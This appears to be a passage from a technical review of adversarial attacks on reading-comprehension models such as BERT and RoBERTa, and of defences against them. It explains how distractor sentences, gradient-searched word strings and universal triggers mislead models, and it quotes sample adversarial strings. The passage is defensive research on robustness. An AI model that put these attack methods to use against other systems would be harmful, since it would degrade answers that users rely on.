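Liu and colleagues trained four models. QANet (2018) learns reading comprehension from scratch. BERT-base, BERT-large and ERNIE 2.0 (Baidu, 2019) had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text. The table gives F1 scores with and without AddSentDiverse.

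| Model | Training | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddAny | AddAnyExtend | AddAnsCtx | AddNegAns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QANet | SQuAD alone | 83.3 | 48.0 | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| QANet | With AddSentDiverse | 80.7 | 73.4 | 54.3 | 61.2 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| BERT-base | SQuAD alone | 88.4 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 74.4 | 69.9 |
| BERT-base | With AddSentDiverse | 88.3 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 61.2 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
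| BERT-large | SQuAD alone | 90.6 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 64.1 | 81.1 | 80.1 |
| BERT-large | With AddSentDiverse | 90.4 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 70.5 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | SQuAD alone | 92.5 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | With AddSentDiverse | 92.2 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 88.3 | 88.1 |

For BERT-base, the defence closed 79% of the gap on AddSent and 91% on AddAny, but only 24% on AddAnyExtend, 18% on AddAnsCtx and 19% on AddNegAns. BERT-large showed the same pattern, with 86% on AddSent, 89% on AddAny and no more than 24% on any other set. ERNIE 2.0 did too, except that its score on AddNegAns fell by a point. It had lost only 3.4 points on that set without a defence, too few for a percentage to mean much.

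Averaging over the five sets hides this pattern. BERT-base's average rose by 16.4 points, and 13.5 of those came from AddSent and AddAny.

Wang and Bansal's results were compatible with a model that had merely learned to spot the sentences that AddSent's grammar rules produce. AddAny uses no grammar rules, so the AddAny result shows that BERT and ERNIE 2.0 must have learned something more. But if they had learned to ignore irrelevant text in general, AddAnyExtend should have been about as easy for them as AddAny, since both add meaningless strings of words. More likely, they learned to discount text that contains many words from the question. The AddAny distractor in the phlogiston passage repeats "absent" three times, whereas AddAnyExtend can mislead a model with words from outside the question. Discounting text for its overlap with the question would be a broader rule than ignoring the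 last sentence, but it would still rely on a superficial cue.

Unlike the other three models, QANet gained no protection against strings of words from training on AddSentDiverse. The training raised its AddSent score by 25.4 points but did not improve its AddAny score. Its scores on AddAnyExtend, AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns fell by between 2.5 and 4.1 points, though much of that may reflect a general decline, since it also lost 2.6 points on ordinary passages. Pre-training may explain the difference between the models, but QANet also has a different architecture, and one model is too few to separate the two effects.

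### Distractors generated from the model itself

Liu and colleagues argue that there are too many kinds of attack to write rules for them all. Their defence starts from a model already trained on SQuAD and looks for text that misleads it. Each round has three steps.

1. Find harmful vectors. The method inserts ten new word vectors, also called embeddings, between two sentences of a training passage and adjusts them until the model gives a wrong answer, while keeping the model itself unchanged.
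2. Turn the vectors into words. For ERNIE 2.0 and the phlogiston question, this produced "something on not absent theory absent nor idea lighter quality", and the model answered "lighter quality".
3. Retrain. The method adds the attacked passages to the training data with the correct answers and trains the model on the enlarged set. The next round attacks the retrained model, using a new random 5% of the training data.

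The first step has to get around the fact that words are discrete. A search can't move gradually from "theory" to "quality", so gradient descent, which improves a solution through many small changes, doesn't apply directly. The method therefore makes each inserted vector a blend of real words. At position i, the vector is

e′ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the embedding of candidate word j and the weights wᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The weights can change gradually even though the words can't. In the second step, the method simply picks the word with the largest weight at each position. The candidate list has at most 200 words, mainly frequent words and words related to the question and passage.

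Gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise a sum of three terms:

L = Lₐ + λLᶜ + R

The answer loss, Lₐ, falls as the model becomes more confident that the answer lies at a chosen place inside the inserted text:

Lₐ = −½ [log P(fake start) + log P(fake end)]

The context loss, Lᶜ, falls as the model becomes less confident in the correct answer, whatever it chooses instead:

Lᶜ = ½ [log P(true start) + log P(true end)]

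Liu and colleagues gave the context loss half the weight of the answer loss (λ = 0.5). The last term, R, adds variety by randomly pushing the inserted text towards or away from the wording of the question in each batch of examples, and it does the same for the answer sentence. The method needs the model's gradients, so it is a white-box attack by the usual definition. Liu and colleagues say they treat the model as a black box, by which they mean only that the method works with any architecture.

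They then removed each term in turn to measure its contribution. The full method raised BERT-base's average over the five attacks from 59.0 to 73.0. It fell to 70.9 without the context loss, 69.7 without the variety term and 64.1 without the answer loss, so most of the benefit came from distractors that contain a tempting wrong answer.

The next table compares the defences on BERT-base. It gives F1, with the share of the gap closed in brackets.

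| Defence | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddAny | AddAnyExtend | AddAnsCtx | AddNegAns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSentDiverse | 88.3 | 80.4 (79%) | 84.9 (91%) | 61.2 (24%) | 76.9 (18%) | 73.5 (19%) |
| Generated distractors | 87.9 | 57.2 (19%) | 83.5 (88%) | 70.7 (50%) | 76.9 (18%) | 76.9 (38%) |
| Both | 87.8 | 81.7 (83%) | 85.2 (92%) | 70.0 (48%) | 79.2 (34%) | 79.2 (50%) |

Liu and colleagues claim that their approach makes models more generally robust, citing an average gain of 4.7 points on AddAnyExtend, AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns across the four models, compared with 1.7 for AddSentDiverse. Most of this gain comes from AddAnyExtend, where scores rose by an average of 11.2 points. The gain on the other two tests averaged about 1.5 points.

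AddAnyExtend is also a poor test of whether this defence generalises, because its distractors closely resemble the ones the defence generates for training. Both are ungrammatical strings of words chosen by a search, though the two searches work differently. AddSent is a harder test because its sentences are grammatical. On AddSent, the defence closed only 19% of the gap for BERT-base, 10% for BERT-large and 22% for ERNIE 2.0.

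Combining the defences worked better than either one alone. BERT-base kept nearly all the protection from each, and on AddAnsCtx the gains roughly added up (2.5 points from each defence, 4.8 from both). Compared with AddSentDiverse alone, the combination raised the average over the five sets by 3.7 points for BERT-base, 2.3 for BERT-large and 1.4 for ERNIE 2.0. This supports training on several kinds of distractor. It is weaker evidence that a model trained on enough kinds will cope with the rest, since the defended BERT-base still had half of its original gap on AddAnyExtend and two thirds on AddAnsCtx.

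### Overlap between training and test distractors

Liu and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why each defence works better against some attacks than others. They measured how similar each distractor was to the question and to the answer sentence, and plotted the two similarities against each other. On this plot, AddSentDiverse's distractors overlapped most with those of AddSent and AddAny, the sets on which it helped most. The distractors from their own method were more widely spread, which they think explains why that method helped against a wider range of attacks.

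On this account, a defence protects against inserted text that resembles its training examples. That fits AddSentDiverse well, but it doesn't explain why the generated distractors, despite their variety, gave so little protection against AddSent.

The similarity measure may be at fault. It compares texts by the sum of their word embeddings, so it treats a fluent sentence and a scrambled version of it as identical. Models evidently treat them differently. For BERT-base, training on sentences closed 91% of the gap on AddAny's strings of words, while training on strings of words closed 19% of the gap on AddSent's sentences.

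The lopsided result makes sense if each defence teaches the easiest rule that works on its own training data. A model that has seen only ungrammatical distractors can learn to skip ungrammatical text, which fails against fluent sentences. AddSentDiverse's distractors are mostly fluent, so a model trained on them needs another cue. If that cue is the surplus of question words, the rule will also work against AddAny. No experiment in these studies has confirmed this explanation. One test would be to train on grammatical distractors that share few words with the question and see whether the protection against AddAny disappears.

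### Small changes to word vectors

Another defence inserts no text at all. It is common in image recognition, where it goes by the name of adversarial training, and it also works on the embeddings of a language model. During training, it shifts each word's vector slightly in whatever direction most increases the model's error, and then trains the model to answer correctly anyway. If x stands for the vectors of the passage and question, a for the correct answer and θ for the model's parameters, the aim is

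min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), a) ]

The inner part finds the most harmful shift δ no larger than ε, and the outer part finds the parameters that keep the average error low despite that shift.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*, adapted this method to reading comprehension. The standard version shifts each occurrence of a word separately, while their version, PQAT, applies one shared shift to all of a word's occurrences in the passage and another to all its occurrences in the question. They trained the base version of RoBERTa four times with each method and averaged the F1 scores.

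| Training | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.5 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Standard vector shifts | 92.1 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| PQAT | 92.3 | 64.7 | 73.6 |

Yang and colleagues report a gain of about 5% from the standard method, but their scores rise by 3.5 points on AddSent and 3.8 on AddOneSent. PQAT adds about one more point. It closes 16% of the gap on AddSent and 21% on AddOneSent.

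The models never saw a distractor in training, so all of this protection is transfer. Ordinary accuracy rose as well. The protection is small, as one would expect, because training on shifted vectors teaches a model to keep its answer when the input changes slightly. This addresses oversensitivity, but insertion attacks exploit overstability.

These figures also provide a baseline for judging the generated distractors, which closed 19% of the gap on AddSent for BERT-base. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but training on strings of words seems to have protected against AddSent's sentences little better than training without distractors.

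### Fixed examples and fresh searches

The high scores on AddAny need qualifying because AddAny tailors each distractor to the model it queries. To test a defence, researchers can either reuse a fixed test set or run the search again on the defended model, which is an adaptive attack. These two methods can give very different results.

Jia and Liang tested each of their four main models on distractors made for the others. Each row of the table gives one model's F1, first without an attack and then on the AddAny distractors made for each of the four models.

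| Model answering | No attack | Made for Match-LSTM, single | Made for Match-LSTM, ensemble | Made for BiDAF, single | Made for BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 7.6 | 44.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 54.1 | 11.7 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 57.1 | 50.4 | 4.8 | 25.0 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 60.9 | 54.8 | 46.4 | 2.7 |

Distractors that cut the single BiDAF model's score to 4.8 left the other three models scoring between 46 and 61. Those three had no defence, and did better only because the search had targeted the single BiDAF model.

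AddSent's distractors are much less specific to one model than AddAny's. The single BiDAF model scored 34.3 on AddSent distractors chosen for it and 40.3 on those chosen for the single Match-LSTM model. The second set caused 85% of the drop in score that the first did, compared with 26% for AddAny. A fixed test set is therefore a reasonable substitute for a fresh AddSent attack but a poor one for a fresh AddAny attack.

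Liu and colleagues don't say which model their AddAny distractors targeted, but the distractors were almost certainly made for models other than the ones they tested. Their undefended models scored between 47.8 and 68.2 on AddAny. When Jia and Liang ran the search directly against a model, its score never exceeded 11.7.

The 91% for BERT-base probably reflects a genuine gain. The comparison was fair because the set targeted neither the defended nor the undefended model. The result shows that the defended model copes with strings of words that mislead other models. Liu and colleagues do not report a new search for ten words that mislead the defended model, so their result does not establish whether one would succeed. Such a search would have been manageable, since Jia and Liang ran AddAny against four models on 1,000 questions each.

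The generated-distractor defence offers some indirect evidence, because each round attacks the latest version of the model. Liu and colleagues found that the loss their search minimises grew over the rounds, which means harmful vectors became harder to find. They didn't report how often the search still succeeded.

The comparison would have been much more misleading if the test set had targeted the undefended model. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attack it used, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms instead of inserting text. It lowered BERT's accuracy on one set of reviews from 92.0% to 5.7%. The researchers then retrained BERT on the same data without any defence, changing only the random seed. The new model scored 45.4% on the examples saved from the first attack,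 an apparent gain of nearly 40 points, but only 3.5% when TextFooler attacked it afresh.

When Si and colleagues added attacked examples to the training data, BERT's accuracy under fresh TextFooler attacks rose only from 3.0% to 9.0%. Some published papers didn't make clear which kind of test the researchers had used, so Si and colleagues had to e-mail them to find out.

### T3, TASA and universal triggers

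Later attacks on reading comprehension could test a defence further, but their inventors mostly tried them on undefended models. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) combines AddSent's approach with a gradient search. It turns the question into a statement with a fake answer, encodes the statement and its grammatical structure as vectors, and adjusts the vectors until the decoded sentence misleads the model. For "Who ended the series in 1989?", it produced "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988."

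The strongest version of T3 cut BERT's F1 from 88.6 to 33.2 when it had access to the model's gradients. Sentences made for another copy of BERT cut it to 36.4, and sentences made for BiDAF cut it to 57.6. Unlike AddAny's distractors, T3's are almost as effective against another copy of the same architecture, but they are much less effective against a different one. People were less affected, scoring 82.9 on the attacked passages and 91.0 on the originals.

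Wang and colleagues also varied the sentence from which the search starts. With the same number of search steps, BERT scored 33.2 when the search started from the question, 55.2 from the answer sentence and 74.4 from a random sentence. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns, both built from the answer sentence, do less harm than AddSent. AddSentDiverse therefore trains models on text built from the question, the most harmful of the three starting points, which counts in its favour even though the protection is narrow.

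Wang and colleagues didn't retrain a model on T3's sentences. They discuss adversarial training as a possible defence and say its main drawback is that defenders usually can't know the kind of attack in advance.

*TASA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) includes a retraining test. Its attack changes a passage in two ways. It replaces words in the answer sentence with synonyms ("Tesla investigated" becomes "Tesla looked into"), and it adds a distractor at the end that keeps the original words but changes the person and the answer ("Charlie investigated"). The attack lowered BERT-base from 88.2 F1 to 50.9. The model scored 67.7 with only the synonyms and 70.9 with only the distractor, so TASA is partly an insertion attack and partly a paraphrasing attack. The drop somewhat overstates the model's errors, because people judged the original answer still correct in only 79% of the examples they checked.

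Cao and colleagues then replaced some of SQuAD's training passages with TASA versions and retrained BERT. Its scores improved on both TASA and AddSent, with little loss on ordinary passages when the share of attacked examples was right. They conclude that the defence can transfer to other attacks, though they show the improvement only in a chart.

This tests transfer only between similar attacks. TASA and AddSent both add a sentence to the end of the passage that keeps many of the question's words but changes names. The retrained model could have done well on AddSent by ignoring the last sentence, as BiDAF apparently did in 2017. Moving AddSent's distractor to the front of the passage would have exposed this, but Cao and colleagues don't report such a test.

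Universal triggers are less like AddSent than either of these attacks. A universal trigger is a single string of words that misleads a model on many passages. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for one trigger for each of four types of question. They fixed a target answer, filled the positions around it with "the", and used gradients to choose replacements that made the target answer more likely across a batch of questions. For "when" questions, one trigger was "its time about january 2014 when may did british".

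With this string at the front of the passage, BiDAF answered "january 2014" to 44.0% of all "when" questions. The trigger also worked on models that the search had not used, succeeding 20.8% of the time on QANet and 31.4% on a version of BiDAF with ELMo word vectors. Triggers for "who" and "where" questions succeeded slightly more often on BiDAF, but only 4.2% and 5.9% of the time on the ELMo version.

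These triggers work mainly by matching the type of answer a question calls for. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, such as "when?" or "who?", BiDAF gave the target answer every time for "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of the time for "why" questions. A trigger can't repeat a question's wording, because it has to work for hundreds of questions. If training on AddSentDiverse makes models rely less on text that repeats the question's wording, it may do little against these triggers. Wallace and colleagues left defences to future work, so they didn't test this.

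In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested retraining against universal triggers on another task, classifying film reviews. Their triggers read more like natural phrases. After each round of training, they generated new triggers and added them to the data for the next round. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.48, so the retrained model still misclassified more than half of the attacked reviews.

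## Tests on other question-answering datasets

Nearly all the experiments so far used SQuAD for both training and testing. A defended model might have learned something about distractors in general, or only something that works on short Wikipedia paragraphs whose questions share much of their wording. Tests on other datasets can help show which, but researchers use "transfer" and "generalisation" for three different results.

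### Three results under one name

Take an undefended model f and a defended model g, and test both on a dataset that played no part in the defence. As before, Acc is a model's average score on ordinary examples and Adv is its average on attacked ones. The defended model may simply do better on the new dataset's ordinary questions:

Acc(g) > Acc(f)

It may lose less when a tester applies the same attack to the new dataset:

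Acc(g) − Adv(g) < Acc(f) − Adv(f)

A model trained to resist distracting text may score higher on a benchmark that has its own attacks, where both the passages and the inserted text are new to the model.

A smaller loss under the same attack is the most direct evidence that a defence transfers across datasets, but it isn't sufficient. Adv(g) should also be higher than Adv(f).

In *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021) trained multilingual BERT on SQuAD and tested it on MLQA, a dataset modelled on SQuAD with questions and passages in seven languages. Their main attack follows AddSentDiverse. They raised ordinary accuracy in some cases and reduced the accuracy lost under attack in others, but did not achieve both together.

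They changed the training data in two ways, by adding machine translations of SQuAD into the other six languages and by adding attacked passages. The table gives F1 averaged over all pairings of question and passage language, with the distractor in the language of the passage.

| Training data | Ordinary MLQA | Attacked MLQA | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English SQuAD | 52.1 | 36.3 | 15.8 |
| English SQuAD and distractors | 50.1 | 44.0 | 6.1 |
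| SQuAD and translations | 58.3 | 36.6 | 21.7 |
| SQuAD, translations and distractors | 57.9 | 57.1 | 0.8 |

The translations raised ordinary accuracy by 6.2 points but hardly changed the score under attack, so the drop caused by the attack grew. The English distractors lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.0 points but cut that drop by more than half. Anyone who tested only ordinary questions would have concluded that the translations helped and the distractors hurt.

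If a model defended on SQuAD does badly on a benchmark with its own attacks, the cause could be the new passages, the new attacks or both. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) applies several attacks to RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from examinations. RoBERTa models trained on one attack generally improved only against that attack and did worse on the other test sets. One exception was training on an attack that replaces the wrong answer options, which also helped against AddSent. All these models were trained on RACE itself, so unfamiliar passages can't explain the failures.

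In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) attacked ELECTRA-Small with one added sentence, which cut its F1 from 83.9 to 29.2. Training with one distractor per passage did not generalise well across "evaluation datasets", but training with four or five gave F1 scores above 70 on most of them. These datasets appear to be versions of SQuAD with different numbers of distractors at the front or the end, so the result is about transfer across attacks. It does not show how the model would do on passages from other sources.

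### Unanswerable questions as a defence

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, measured how much performance fell under the same attack on five datasets besides SQuAD. Their defence was to train models on SQuAD 2.0, the 2018 version to which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang added unanswerable questions. A model trained on it can return an empty answer. To reject an unanswerable question, the model has to notice a small mismatch between the question and a passage that uses much the same words. Resisting an insertion attack seems to need the same skill.

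Tran and colleagues trained the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a variant of BERT designed to represent spans of text better. They trained each model once on the original dataset, SQuAD 1.1, and once on SQuAD 2.0. Neither dataset contains inserted sentences, so any protection against them would also be transfer across attacks.

The attack resembles AddOneSent. For a question about the water body to the east, for example, it appended a sentence naming "Sea" as the water body to the west. Nobody corrected the appended sentences, and of 100 that Tran and colleagues inspected, 44 were fluent and meaningful, 25 were meaningful but clumsy and 31 were meaningless.

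The next table gives F1 on SQuAD's answerable questions, before and after the attack.

| Model | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0, free to abstain | SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 → 63.8 | 78.4 → 55.2 | 88.5 → 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 → 70.5 | 84.8 → 58.0 | 91.4 → 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 → 68.6 | 85.8 → 58.9 | 91.3 → 75.8 |

When the SQuAD 2.0 models could abstain, they scored lower under attack than the SQuAD 1.1 models. But the attack led them to replace a correct answer with a wrong one less often, on 8% to 11% of questions compared with 25% to 29% for the SQuAD 1.1 models. On another 15% to 21%, the SQuAD 2.0 models switched from the correct answer to no answer. F1 gives no credit for either error, although a user would often prefer no answer to a wrong one.

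Tran and colleagues then looked at the SQuAD 2.0 models' second choices on the questions where those models had wrongly abstained. These scored between 42.5 and 47.6 F1, close to the SQuAD 1.1 models' first choices on the same questions, so the SQuAD 2.0 models had often ranked a good answer just below "unanswerable".

The researchers therefore removed the option to abstain. The SQuAD 2.0 models then matched the others on ordinary passages and beat them under attack. On average, they closed about 26% of the gap, much less than the 79% or more that AddSentDiverse closed on AddSent with BERT.

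### Results on five MRQA datasets

Tran and colleagues also tested the models on five datasets from MRQA 2019, a shared task on how well reading-comprehension models generalise. They applied the same attack to each dataset and again forced the SQuAD 2.0 models to answer. The table shows F1 averaged over the three models, with the result for the SQuAD 1.1 models first in each pair and the result for the SQuAD 2.0 models second.

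| Dataset | Questions | Passages | Ordinary | Attacked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search queries | Wikipedia | 60.6 / 59.8 | 27.6 / 32.3 | 33.0 / 27.5 |
| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | 65.1 / 58.6 | 46.1 / 43.2 | 19.0 / 15.4 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | Web snippets | 62.2 / 62.4 | 51.9 / 57.1 | 10.3 / 5.3 |
| SearchQA | Jeopardy | Web snippets | 27.1 / 30.3 | 24.2 / 29.0 | 2.9 / 1.3 |
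| NewsQA | Crowdworkers | News articles | 57.7 / 57.5 | 46.7 / 49.6 | 11.0 / 7.9 |
| Average | | | 54.5 / 53.7 | 39.3 / 42.3 | 15.2 / 11.4 |

Under attack, the SQuAD 2.0 models lost 11.4 points on average, compared with 15.2 for the SQuAD 1.1 models. The SQuAD 2.0 models' average score under attack was 3.0 points higher, which is about 20% of the SQuAD 1.1 models' loss. Most of the protection seen on SQuAD therefore carried over to the other datasets, though that protection was modest.

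HotpotQA was the only dataset where the SQuAD 2.0 models scored lower on attacked passages than the SQuAD 1.1 models, by 2.9 points on average. The attack lowered their scores by less, but their ordinary scores were also lower. The drop came entirely from SpanBERT, whose ordinary score fell from 66.2 to 51.9 with SQuAD 2.0 training and whose attacked score fell from 46.4 to 32.3, so the attack lowered its score by almost the same amount with either training set. BERT and RoBERTa scored 1.9 and 3.5 points higher under attack with SQuAD 2.0 training. Tran and colleagues don't explain SpanBERT's drop. A generally bad training run seems unlikely, because the same model's ordinary scores on the other four datasets were all within about a point of its SQuAD 1.1 counterpart's.

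On SearchQA, the SQuAD 2.0 models scored 4.8 points higher under attack than the SQuAD 1.1 models. The attack lowered the SQuAD 1.1 models' scores by only 2.9 points, so resistance to it can't explain the whole gain. Most of the gain comes from RoBERTa, whose score without the attack rose from 22.8 to 33.0. The other two models each gained less than two points under attack. SearchQA is also a weak test of any defence, because the models answer so few questions correctly that an attack can't lower their scores much.

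Tran and colleagues call the SQuAD 2.0 models' robustness "consistently superior", and these models did lose fewer points in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was RoBERTa on NewsQA, where the loss grew from 7.0 to 8.1 points.

Losses also differed greatly between datasets and were largest on Natural Questions, whose questions are search-engine queries from people who hadn't seen the passage. Such a query may share few words with the sentence that answers it, so a distractor built from the query would easily match it more closely. This can't be the whole explanation, because losses were much smaller on TriviaQA, SearchQA and NewsQA, whose questioners didn't write from the passage either.

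### Forced answers and the negation attack

Forcing a model to answer only makes sense if the tester already knows that the question has an answer. That was true of every question in these comparisons, and forcing answers put the two groups of models on equal terms, since the SQuAD 1.1 models had never learned to abstain. In ordinary use, this information is seldom available. The SQuAD 2.0 models scored between 72 and 82 F1 on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions when they could abstain, but they would score zero if forced to answer.

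The forced scores therefore measure how well a model ranks possible answers, but not how robust it would be if it also had to decide whether to answer. On SQuAD, the SQuAD 2.0 models lost their advantage when they were free to abstain. Tran and colleagues report only forced scores for these models on the five MRQA datasets, so it isn't known whether the same would happen there.

Tran and colleagues suspected that the models used a superficial cue to decide whether to abstain. In SQuAD 2.0, an unanswerable question usually resembles some sentence in the passage but conflicts with it in one detail. A model could find the sentence most like the question and abstain if the two conflict, without considering the rest of the passage. If models do this, inserting a sentence that resembles the question but obviously contradicts it should make them abstain even though the passage still contains the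 real answer.

Their negation attack inserts such a sentence, made by putting "not" before the first adjective in the question, adding a fake answer and turning the result into a statement. For example, one question asks what choice "is typically left independent", and the distractor is "base64 choice is typically left not independent". People would easily see that this doesn't answer the question.

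When the SQuAD 2.0 models were allowed to abstain, the attack lowered their F1 scores by 57 to 61 points, compared with 23 to 27 for the earlier attack.

| Model | Ordinary F1 | F1 under negation | Correct answer replaced by none | Correct answer replaced by a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.8 | 24.2 | 45.4% | 17.7% |
| RoBERTa | 78.1 | 21.0 | 41.8% | 17.5% |
| SpanBERT | 87.3 | 28.6 | 37.9% | 22.8% |

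The many wrongful abstentions fit the suspected shortcut. The wrong answers fit it less well, because a model that had detected the contradiction should not have answered from the distractor. Some of the errors may occur because the models miss the word "not". Tran and colleagues give no scores for the SQuAD 1.1 models under this attack, or for the SQuAD 2.0 models when forced to answer. Either set of scores would help to separate this fault from the shortcut.

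Average scores can also understate the effect of an attack on unanswerable questions. When Tran and colleagues added AddOneSent-style distractors to these questions, the SQuAD 2.0 models lost only 1 to 4 points. The models switched from correctly abstaining to giving an answer on 10% to 11% of the questions, but they switched from wrongly answering to abstaining on another 7% to 10%, which offset most of the loss.

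Two members of the team later tried to remove the shortcut. Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, changed both the training data and the way a model abstains. Standard training treats "unanswerable" as though it were a span of text, located at a special marker before the question. In their version, the model gives each word i a score sᵢ as the start of an answer and each word j a score eⱼ as the end. It abstains when even the best span has a negative total:

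max over i ≤ j of (sᵢ + eⱼ) < 0

Training then lowers these scores for every word of a passage that doesn't contain an answer. The modified data adds a second, synthetic answer to about 20% of the answerable questions. In SQuAD 2.0 every question has one answer or none, so a model can safely judge a question from a single matching sentence. This approach should be less useful when some passages contain two answers.

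Together, the changes reduced the average drop in F1 under AddOneSent and negation attacks from 40.7 to 13.2 points. When Tran and Kretchmar tested each change separately, they found that the synthetic answers accounted for the better resistance to attacks, while the new way of abstaining improved accuracy on kinds of unanswerable questions that SQuAD 2.0 doesn't contain.

On new data, the models improved only on unanswerable questions. On ACE-whQA, a dataset from outside SQuAD, average F1 rose by 14.2 and 17.5 points on two kinds of unanswerable questions. On its answerable questions, the new models scored 66.3 and the standard ones 66.5. The greater resistance to attacks came with a drop from 83.3 to 78.4 on SQuAD's own answerable questions.

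### Searching for a mixture of attacks

Maharana and Bansal wanted to improve ordinary accuracy on other datasets as well as robustness. They trained RoBERTa on SQuAD 2.0 and attacked it in six ways, four that insert distractors and two that paraphrase. They then trained the model further on a mixture that paired each original example with an attacked one, choosing among the six attacks with equal probability.

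| Test | Change to the example | F1 before mixed training | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD 2.0 | None | 81.17 | 78.83 |
| AddSentDiverse | One distractor | 65.50 | 68.00 |
| AddKSentDiverse | Two distractors | 45.31 | 79.44 |
| AddAnswerPosition | Distractor that contains the correct answer | 68.91 | 80.16 |
| InvalidateAnswer | Distractor in place of the answer sentence | 77.75 | 91.41 |
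| PerturbAnswer | Synonyms in the answer sentence | 71.97 | 76.42 |
| PerturbQuestion | Reworded question | 43.67 | 60.91 |

All six scores rose, but ordinary F1 fell by 2.3 points. On NewsQA, the same procedure lowered ordinary F1 by 0.3 points. After the mixed training, the model scored 11 points higher with two distractors in the passage than with one, which is hard to believe, and Maharana and Bansal don't explain it. The tests also aren't entirely fair to the model, since a person who answered 96 attacked questions got only 85.6% right.

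To avoid the loss of ordinary accuracy, they searched for a better mixture. They call a mixture a policy, and it specifies which attacks to use and how often. The search repeats a cycle:

1. Choose a policy and apply it to the SQuAD training data.
2. Train the model on the original and attacked examples.
3. Measure its F1 on a development set, a group of labelled questions kept apart from the training data.
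4. Use that score as a reward to guide the choice of the next policy.

They compared two ways of making the choice. AutoAugment, a method from image recognition, uses reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to find policies that earn high rewards. Each policy has three parts, and each part combines one of the four distractor attacks or none, one of the two paraphrases or none, and one of six probabilities. That gives 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 possible parts and 90³ = 729,000 policies. The search took more than a thousand training runs. BayesAugment, their own method, adjusts the probabilities of all the combinations at once. It needed only 100 runs because it picks promising settings using a statistical model of how the probabilities affect the reward.

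For each new domain or language, the reward came from a development set in that domain or language. The next table gives F1 on separate test questions. All the models were trained on English SQuAD. For the other languages, a system translated the questions and passages into English, the model answered, and the system mapped the answer back to the original passage.

| Test questions | No attacked examples | Equal mixture | AutoAugment | BayesAugment |
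|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 80.64 | 78.42 | 81.06 | 80.88 |
| NewsQA | 44.95 | 46.30 | 46.82 | 48.95 |
| TriviaQA | 36.01 | 37.83 | 37.88 | 40.99 |
| MLQA, German | 57.56 | 58.27 | not tested | 59.02 |
| XQuAD, Russian | 60.81 | 61.87 | not tested | 63.03 |
| XQuAD, Turkish | 40.49 | 41.04 | not tested | 41.95 |

BayesAugment added 4.0 points on NewsQA, 5.0 on TriviaQA, and between 1.5 and 2.2 in the other languages. These figures all measure accuracy on ordinary questions, so they are not evidence that the models would resist an attack on the same datasets.

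Maharana and Bansal conclude that models can generalise "without any training data from the target domain or language". This is true only in that the model never trains directly on the target questions. The search can train a hundred or more models, and it keeps the policy that does best on labelled questions from the target. They describe this development set as small. It had about 550 questions each for Russian and Turkish, but 10,000 for TriviaQA.

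The experiment therefore tests adaptation to a known target. It shows that labelled questions from a domain can help choose useful training examples from elsewhere. This is valuable when the domain has too few labelled questions to train on. The experiment can't show that one defence, fixed in advance, will help on a dataset its designers have never seen.

The equal mixture is closer to such a test because it involves no search. It gained 1.4 points on the NewsQA test set and 1.8 on the TriviaQA test set, roughly a third of BayesAugment's gains. In the other languages, it achieved between 38% and 49% of BayesAugment's gain, and only the Russian result was significant at the 5% level. It made almost no difference on the NewsQA development questions. Any benefit to ordinary accuracy without guidance from the target is therefore small and uncertain.

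It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from distractors. AutoAugment's best policy for NewsQA used only synonyms in two of its three parts, and the third combined synonyms with AddSentDiverse. BayesAugment's policy for the same target also used synonyms but relied much more on distractors.

### Fake documents in HotpotQA

Jiang and Bansal used adversarial training for a different purpose, to stop models from skipping a step in HotpotQA questions that are meant to require facts from two articles. One question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked. One article identifies the company as Tata Consultancy Services, and the other gives its headquarters as Mumbai. If no other document in the context mentions a headquarters, a model can find "Mumbai" without identifying Warrier's employer. Jiang and Bansal found this kind of shortcut in 26 of the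 50 questions they sampled.

Their attack copies the document that contains the answer, changes "Mumbai" to "Delhi" and renames the company. The fake document still fits the last part of the question but is no longer connected to Warrier. They checked 50 attacked examples and found none in which the fake answer contradicted the real one.

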